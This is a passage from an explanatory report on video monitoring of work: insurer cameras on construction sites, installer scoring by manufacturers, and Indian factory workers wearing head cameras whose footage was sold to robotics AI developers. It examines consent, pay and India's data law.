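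Fewer claims can also mean that injured workers claim less often. Arrowsight's founder said the system reduces "possible fraud". A risk manager at the builder Suffolk said Zurich's engineers receive flagged videos and join coaching sessions. The insurer that pays a worker's claim can therefore see footage of that worker's mistakes, and the announcement sets no limit on using it to dispute the claim. The insurer Chubb lists a similar video service for contractors and says one benefit is the collection of "historical evidence".

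Contractors can save a lot on premiums. The claims rating of Posillico, a New York company that builds roads and bridges, fell from 0.65 to 0.25 after it adopted the cameras. On a base premium of $1 million, that would cut the bill from $650,000 to $250,000. There was no comparison group, and Posillico's rating was already much better than the average of 1.0 when it started. Zurich has since extended the coaching to other large projects, including data centers, according to Mann Publications' *Newswire Construction*.

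### Contract terms and measured outcomes

Other manufacturers have tied their products more closely to approved installers. The heating company Daikin ships one of its heat pumps locked. According to its *Smart tools that save you time, wherever you are*, an installer can unlock the pump only with a registered account and completed online training. The warranty begins when the installer registers the finished job in Daikin's app.

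Tesla's *Quick Reference Guide* (2025) describes a score for installers of its Powerwall home battery, planned to start in early 2026. The score uses no photos and combines test results and error data from the battery, a certification exam for installers, how soon the customer starts using the app, and a customer survey. Installers' average scores make up 80% of their company's score, and the survey makes up the other 20%. A quarter of each installer's score depends on whether the battery is registered within a week and whether the customer then logs into the app within another week. Up to 40% of the company's score therefore depends at least partly on what customers do or think. The score affects which companies receive customer leads and how prominently they appear on Tesla's website.

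Tesla calls the test and activation data objective because nobody enters it by hand. But a log can accurately record that an internet test failed without showing whether the installer or the customer's router caused the failure. The test matters because Tesla grants the full ten-year warranty only to batteries with an internet connection. Tesla promises a process for reviewing disputed jobs and says the score is not meant as punishment, but a company that drops down the list of recommended installers still loses business.

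The claim that such systems have moved power from installers to manufacturers rests only on contract terms and program rules. No measured outcomes for ChargePoint, Daikin or Tesla support it, such as how often the checks fail, how many disputed results change, or what installers earn before and after. Service Stream's figures cover speed and accuracy, and Zurich's cover insurance claims. Zurich's requirement is firmer evidence of power, because a New York contractor on a wrap-up project must accept the cameras or find another insurer.

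Manufacturers also had some of this power before they used photos to check work. Rexel's distributor listing, *Station Installation and Validation*, describes an in-person ChargePoint validation in which customers had to pay for a second check if the installation failed the first. Photos later made checking cheaper for ChargePoint.

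## Head cameras in Indian factories and the sale of footage to AI developers

In 2026, reporters found workers in several Indian factories wearing cameras on their heads for most of a shift. Startups collected this first-person ("egocentric") video to sell to companies that train robots, whereas photo checks like ChargePoint's record a job to judge it. Workers who asked about the cameras were told that the devices measured efficiency or would impress clients, and those whom reporters interviewed received no extra pay. At two factories near Delhi, workers wore the cameras less and less, and the filming ended after about two weeks.

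### Collectors, factories and buyers

The practice became widely known in early April, when a video of tailors sewing with cameras on their foreheads went viral. Factory owners denied filming workers for AI developers or knowing about it, according to Arab News' *Viral video sparks worry over Indian workers training their own replacements* (2026). The factory in the video is in Gurugram, near Delhi, and belongs to Pearl Global Industries, according to Scroll's *How Big Tech is harnessing the data of Indian factory workers*. Pearl Global employs more than 30,000 people in five countries and supplies brands such as Zara and Gap.

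The cameras came from Egolab.AI, which two teenagers from the state of Maharashtra founded in January 2026. When Scroll asked about the Gurugram factory, Egolab's head of business operations said the company had obtained consent there, in effect confirming its role. In March, Build AI, a US startup registered six months earlier, bought Egolab for a price that one of Egolab's founders put at "seven figures". Egolab also supplied cameras to Ken India, a textile company in Maharashtra, and to Pearl Apparel, a smaller garment maker outside Delhi that has no connection with Pearl Global.

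Egolab is one of many collectors. Telecomlive's *Egocentric data collection fuels AI robotics growth in India* reports that about 50 people at an electronics factory in Ahmedabad wore GoPro cameras while assembling components. In NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026), a reporter watched three men hand cameras and smart glasses to workers at Texworth, a textile factory in the southern city of Karur. Journalists from the news agency AFP saw eight people wearing similar equipment at a Karur textile factory, possibly the same one. Their report, Dawn's *Folding clothes, making coffee and sandwich* (2026), names the supplier as Objectways, a data company with offices in India and the United States.

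The buyers are hard to identify. A document from the startup Egolab lists Tesla, Boston Dynamics and Figure AI as customers, but none of the three has confirmed the claim. Objectways counts Fortune 500 companies among its clients. It also works with SageMaker, Amazon's platform for building machine-learning models, but that doesn't mean Amazon buys the footage. Reporters have not traced any factory's video to a particular robot. There is no reliable count of the people filmed, although DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026) puts the number in the thousands.

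### Why robots need film of human hands

Language models learned from text already on the internet, but no comparable archive exists of people using their hands. To collect training data for robots, developers can have a person steer a robot by remote control, or do a task while holding a gripper shaped like a robot's hand. Both methods work well but are slow and expensive. Simulation is cheap, but simulators still represent weight, friction and softness poorly. A head camera films real work at little cost and shows the hands from roughly where a robot's cameras would be.

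After recording, annotators label the video and check its quality. Software then tracks each object's position and speed and overlays a digital skeleton on the worker's arms and fingers, frame by frame, as The Federal explains. Engineers map these movements onto a robot's arms. From the resulting pairs of images and movements, a model learns a "visuomotor policy", which is a rule for choosing the next movement from what the camera sees:

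next movement = policy(current image)

If a tailor's hand is 10 centimeters from a sleeve in one frame and 8 centimeters away in the next, a model trained on those two frames learns that the hand should move 2 centimeters toward the sleeve in similar scenes. But video does not measure how hard the fingers grip. An Objectways employee told NPR that a robot trained to grip India's stainless steel plates could crush an American ceramic one, so the company also pays Americans to film their housework.

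Developers want a great deal of varied footage. Stellaris Venture Partners, an investment firm, estimated that robotics labs will need between 100 million and 1 billion hours over the next two to three years. Another version of the estimate puts the cost at $15 to $50 an hour, or $1.5 billion to $50 billion in total. But a person in the industry told The Economic Times in May that footage that used to sell for $10 to $15 an hour now sold for $3 to $4, because so many collectors had entered the market. At that price, 100 million hours would cost $300 million to $400 million.

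### What factories and workers received

Factories received payment for letting collectors in, while workers reported getting nothing extra, according to GoodElectronics' *Indian factory workers raise concerns over AI data collection and automation*, a summary of a Guardian investigation that gives no amounts. Egolab offered factories a free efficiency report instead of payment, which its software produced from the footage. At Pearl Global and Pearl Apparel, the workers got a carton of mango drink.

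Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons at Texworth, earns $90 a month for working six days a week from about 9 a.m. to 6 p.m., or around 38 cents an hour. If an hour of her footage sold for $3 to $4, it would bring in eight to ten times what she earned while filming it. The seller would keep less than the difference, because it also has to pay for cameras, labeling and unusable clips. She had worn a camera three times before the NPR reporter told her what the recordings were for.

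The table compares what people who wore the cameras in five places said they had heard and received.

| Who wore the camera | What they heard about its purpose | Payment for filming |
|---|---|---|
| Tailors at Pearl Global, Gurugram | Measuring their working time, or "training" | A mango drink |
| Tailors at Pearl Apparel, near Delhi | Showing clients the quality of their work | A mango drink |
| Packer at Texworth, Karur | Nothing | None reported |
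| Market vendors, Bengaluru | Training robots | 300 rupees an hour, later about 200 |
| Woman filming housework, Chennai | Training robots | 250 rupees an hour |

The efficiency explanation was partly true. In a sample of its report, Egolab compared the "best worker" with the "worst worker" and estimated that employees were idle for 2.2 hours a day, costing 33,000 rupees (about $350) in lost output. It also told the employer that people from other workstations had gathered near the wearer of one numbered camera between 2:00 and 3:30 p.m. At Pearl Global, the camera team wrote each device's serial number next to the wearer's staff number, so a manager could easily have identified the wearer.

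Nobody has published a test of how accurate these reports are. A tailor asking a colleague for thread would look much like one chatting, and the software would have to tell them apart using footage from a camera that points wherever the wearer looks. There is no evidence that either factory near Delhi received a finished report or disciplined anyone because of one.

Egolab's documents describe the wearers as volunteers who can withdraw at any time. Workers at Pearl Global told Scroll that nobody had asked for their consent, aloud or in writing. Egolab's head of business operations said the company had obtained consent "in our own way" and didn't explain what that meant.

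### The tailors who opened the cameras

At Pearl Apparel, human resources staff told tailors that clients would see the quality of their work and place more orders, which would lead to pay rises. Some of the tailors suspected that the footage was for AI. A young tailor and his friends pried the cameras open, took out the memory cards and played the files on their phones. They found three-minute clips of their hands and work, with audio of everything they had said. This account comes from The India Forum's *AI Needs Human Hands. Indian Workers Resist* (2026), which republished an openDemocracy investigation based on interviews with 20 workers.

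Egolab says it blurs faces and mutes voices in the data it passes on. The tailors' discovery shows that the camera team collected the conversations, though the company could have edited the clips later. The team took the devices away at the end of each shift, so Egolab had custody of the footage. The tailors could not have checked what was on the cameras without opening them.

Workers asked to remove the cameras and were refused, so they repeatedly took them off and put them back on, which spoiled the footage. Many left them off after going to the toilet. Others complained that the batteries heated up against their temples and gave them headaches. One woman said her supervisor kept telling her to put the camera back on. A middle manager at Pearl Apparel said that senior managers called to complain that the productivity analysis couldn't work this way, but that no worker wore the camera for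 all eight hours. Supervisors could say little in favor of the cameras, since nobody had told them what the cameras were for either.

At Pearl Global, the filming coincided with a wave of strikes over wages in Delhi's industrial belt. The factory's workers stopped work for over an hour, and the next morning more than a thousand refused to enter until the company agreed to pay the new minimum wage. After they returned, filming resumed for a day or two, but workers cooperated less and less, and then it stopped. Filming also ended at Pearl Apparel.

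The resistance probably helped to end the filming, since half-worn cameras produce poor data, but other explanations are possible. The strikes were about pay, and the camera team had told workers at Pearl Global they would need to wear them for only a week. Neither factory has explained the decision, and neither Egolab nor Build AI answered openDemocracy's questions. It is unclear whether anyone deleted or sold the footage already collected.

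### Vendors and home workers who agreed

In May, the US staffing company Instawork began recruiting vendors in Bengaluru's New Thippasandra market (Kava 2026, *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them*). Its representatives told vendors that the footage would train robots, and several heard that the robots might one day do their jobs. Sushmitha, a tailor, said this didn't feel okay, "but we are getting paid for it now".

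The pay helps explain why vendors agreed to film. At 300 rupees an hour for five hours, a vendor earned 1,500 rupees a day while still running the shop. At the time, a tailor at Pearl Global earned 18,500 rupees a month for eight-hour shifts, after a pay rise in April. Even after Instawork cut the rate to about 200 rupees an hour, a day of filming paid about 1.4 times the tailor's daily wage.

But the vendors had nothing in writing, and they said nobody had warned them of the cut. Instawork told Kava that contributors review the rate before accepting work and can ask the company to delete their data, but none of the vendors she interviewed knew of any way to request deletion. Their customers, whose hands and money also appear in the footage, weren't part of the spoken agreement.

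Falling prices for footage may have caused the cut. At 300 rupees, or a little over $3, the wearer's fee would use up nearly all of a sale price of $3 to $4. This gives collectors a reason to prefer factories, where they can get footage without paying the wearer. According to eWeek's *Singapore's Robot Boom Has a Worker Data Problem* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's reporting, similar footage costs more than $30 an hour in the United States. Collectors usually negotiate with factory managers rather than workers, and some owners, worried about their margins, have resisted direct payments to workers.

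Some people are employed only to record footage. Rani N., a 21-year-old engineering graduate, records about 90 four-minute videos a day in a mock apartment at Objectways, mostly of herself folding towels. She knows what the footage is for and called the work "tolerable". Instawork advertises similar jobs in rented kitchens that pay 25,000 rupees a month, with a supervisor and training.

### The government's inquiry

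The Indian government began looking into egocentric video because of filming in private homes. Pronto, an app for booking household help, ran a pilot in which workers wore outward-facing cameras while cleaning and cooking. According to *Govt to look into Pronto's in-home AI recording pilot amid privacy concerns* (Sharma, 2026), government sources told the news site Moneycontrol on May 25, 2026, that the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology was examining the pilot. Pronto said it filmed only on selected jobs where customers had explicitly agreed to it.

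The ministry's questions also seem to cover Human Archive, a US startup that collects footage through home-service companies. MEXC's *Human archive lands $8.2M for robot training data amid India privacy probe* (2026) describes an examination of how such startups obtain consent and collect data. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *India Probes AI Data Collection Practices Amid Privacy Concerns* (2026) calls it an investigation into Human Archive itself. None of these accounts mentions the factories. Pasi's *Egocentric Data Collection and India's Governance Gap* (2026) reports that the ministry was still examining Pronto in late August. The ministry has apparently published no findings.

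Pasi points out that Pronto's privacy promises mostly concern the customer, although the worker wears the camera. *The unspoken cost of advancing Physical AI*, by the digital-rights group SFLC.in, adds that it is unclear whether workers can refuse, as customers can. Workers who depend on the app for their next job may feel they have to agree.

### What Indian law gives an employee

Most of India's 2023 Digital Personal Data Protection Act is not yet in force. The government issued the detailed rules on November 13, 2025, according to Nishith Desai Associates' *A New Dawn*. Companies got 18 months to comply, and in January 2026 the IT ministry proposed shortening this to 12, according to Storyboard18's *MeitY seeks industry views on fast-tracking DPDP Act rollout*. In June 2026, however, the law firm Economic Laws Practice still expected the main provisions to take effect by May 2027 (*Power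 of the Central Government to call for information*). Egolab told factories that its filming complied with the Act, but this meant little in the spring of 2026 because the consent rules did not yet apply.

Even once they do, an employer may not need a worker's consent, because section 7(i) lets companies process personal data without it for the purposes of employment or to protect the employer from loss. Pasi thinks that this would plausibly cover filming workers to measure productivity, but not selling the footage to AI companies. On that reading, an employer could make a tailor wear a camera but would need the tailor's permission to sell the footage to a robot maker. The Act also ties the rights to see and erase one's data to having agreed to share it, so a tailor filmed under section 7(i) might have neither right, whereas a European employee can already demand a copy.

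Anonymization creates a second gap. Footage is clearly personal data while a serial number links it to a staff number. Once Egolab has removed that link, blurred the faces and pooled the clips, the Act may no longer cover them. Pasi notes that the Act contains no explicit test for when this happens, so a collector could argue that the recordings it sells fall outside the law. Companies also have up to three months to respond to a worker's grievance.

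Clifton Rosario, a national vice president of the All India Central Council of Trade Unions, makes a constitutional argument. Article 23 forbids forced labor, and the Supreme Court held in 1982 that poverty can be a form of force. Rosario told Kava that a vendor's agreement therefore doesn't settle whether the arrangement is legal. Applying the ruling this way would be a bold extension, particularly for vendors who earned well above a factory wage. The argument seems stronger for a factory worker whose supervisor orders the camera back on.

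### Who gains if the robots learn

The workers mainly fear that the footage will help machines take their jobs. Amarjeet Kaur, general secretary of the All India Trade Union Congress, told Arab News that the country must protect people's livelihoods as the technology arrives. By her organization's count, only 80 million of India's 670 million workers have any legal protection at work. Amit Basole, an economist at Azim Premji University, doubts that the government could retrain displaced workers quickly enough.

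Collectors reply that better work will follow. Ravi Shankar, the head of Objectways, says some jobs "are supposed to be taken over" so that people can do better things. He told NPR that his Indian clients want robots for jobs they can't fill or especially grueling ones, such as tapping rubber trees and removing stems from chilies. Manish Agarwal, the founder of another collector, Humyn Labs, imagines a welder in India managing a welding robot in Prague. These predictions come from people who sell the footage, and neither company has promised such a job to anyone it films.

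Cost is a better reason to doubt that robots will soon replace Indian factory workers. One home robot already on sale costs $20,000, more than 18 years of Kirubakaran's wages, before electricity. Shankar and Astha Kapoor, co-founder of the Aapti Institute, a research organization in Bengaluru, expect robots to remain more expensive than human workers in India. Kapoor also warns that investors may be exaggerating how soon such robots will arrive.

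However, Indian tailors could also lose their jobs to robots in other countries. India's textile industry employs about 45 million people directly, and the country is the world's sixth-largest exporter of textiles and clothing. Suppose a sewing robot also cost $20,000 and could replace an American worker earning $30,000 a year. It would pay for itself in eight months, apart from running costs, and the brand might then move its orders out of Gurugram. Indian workers' low wages, which protect them from robots at home, would not prevent this. The risk depends on whether robots learn to handle cloth well, which was still difficult for them in mid-2026. The footage is meant to solve that problem.

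Workers do gain new income, but probably not for long, because collectors need many people only for a while and the price of an hour of footage has already fallen by more than half. A worker who refused to take part would lose the money without preventing the change, since one person's footage makes almost no difference to a dataset of millions of hours.

### Consent, a share of the money, or bargaining

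It is unclear under both Indian employment practice and the new data law who owns a recorded skill. An employer could argue that it owns the footage because it pays for the workers' hours and supplies the sewing machines, but the wage was for making shirts, and the film is a second product that a different buyer pays for. The question also arises in richer countries. Meta recorded its American employees' keystrokes and mouse movements to train AI agents, then paused the program after a security lapse exposed some of the records, according to eWeek.

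One remedy is separate written consent, so that agreeing to a productivity study doesn't also permit a sale to robot makers. Rosario wants a contract that states the terms and fully discloses the purpose. This would have helped Sonu Kumar, a tailor at Pearl Global who said he would have preferred not to wear the camera if he had known it was for training a robot. Separate consent works only if workers can refuse without penalty, which is hard to guarantee when the supervisor who asks for a signature also decides who gets overtime. The Bengaluru vendors knew the purpose but still had no protection when the rate fell.

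Giving workers a share of the revenue would address their pay directly. If a collector sold footage for $3.50 an hour and passed on 30%, Kirubakaran would receive $1.05 an hour on top of her wage, bringing her total to almost four times her normal pay. Twelve days of filming for six hours a day would earn her about $76 extra, most of a month's wages. A fixed fee for each recorded hour would be easier to enforce than a royalty, because nobody can say how much one tailor's clips contributed to a model trained on footage of thousands of people. Collectors could still avoid paying by moving to factories or countries that don't require it.

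Kapoor favors collective rights to such data rather than individual consent, because the harm extends beyond the person filmed. If robots learn to sew from footage of Pearl Global's tailors, tailors in other factories may also lose work, without having been asked. A union could negotiate limits on filming, a fee and a deletion date, much as the Teamsters negotiated limits on cameras at UPS. The strikes near Delhi show that factory workers there can win concessions together.

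Many of them, however, have no union to bargain for them. In Manesar, an industrial area near Gurugram, contract workers in car-parts factories typically have no written contract or formal way to complain, and depend on 30-day renewals, according to New Left Review. A survey found that more than 60% of workers in the area had never received a payslip. A collective agreement at one factory would also not cover tailors at other factories, so Kapoor's approach would need industry-wide rules or a law. Neither could recover footage already in circulation. In December 2025, for example, Build AI put 100,000 hours of first-person video online for anyone to download.
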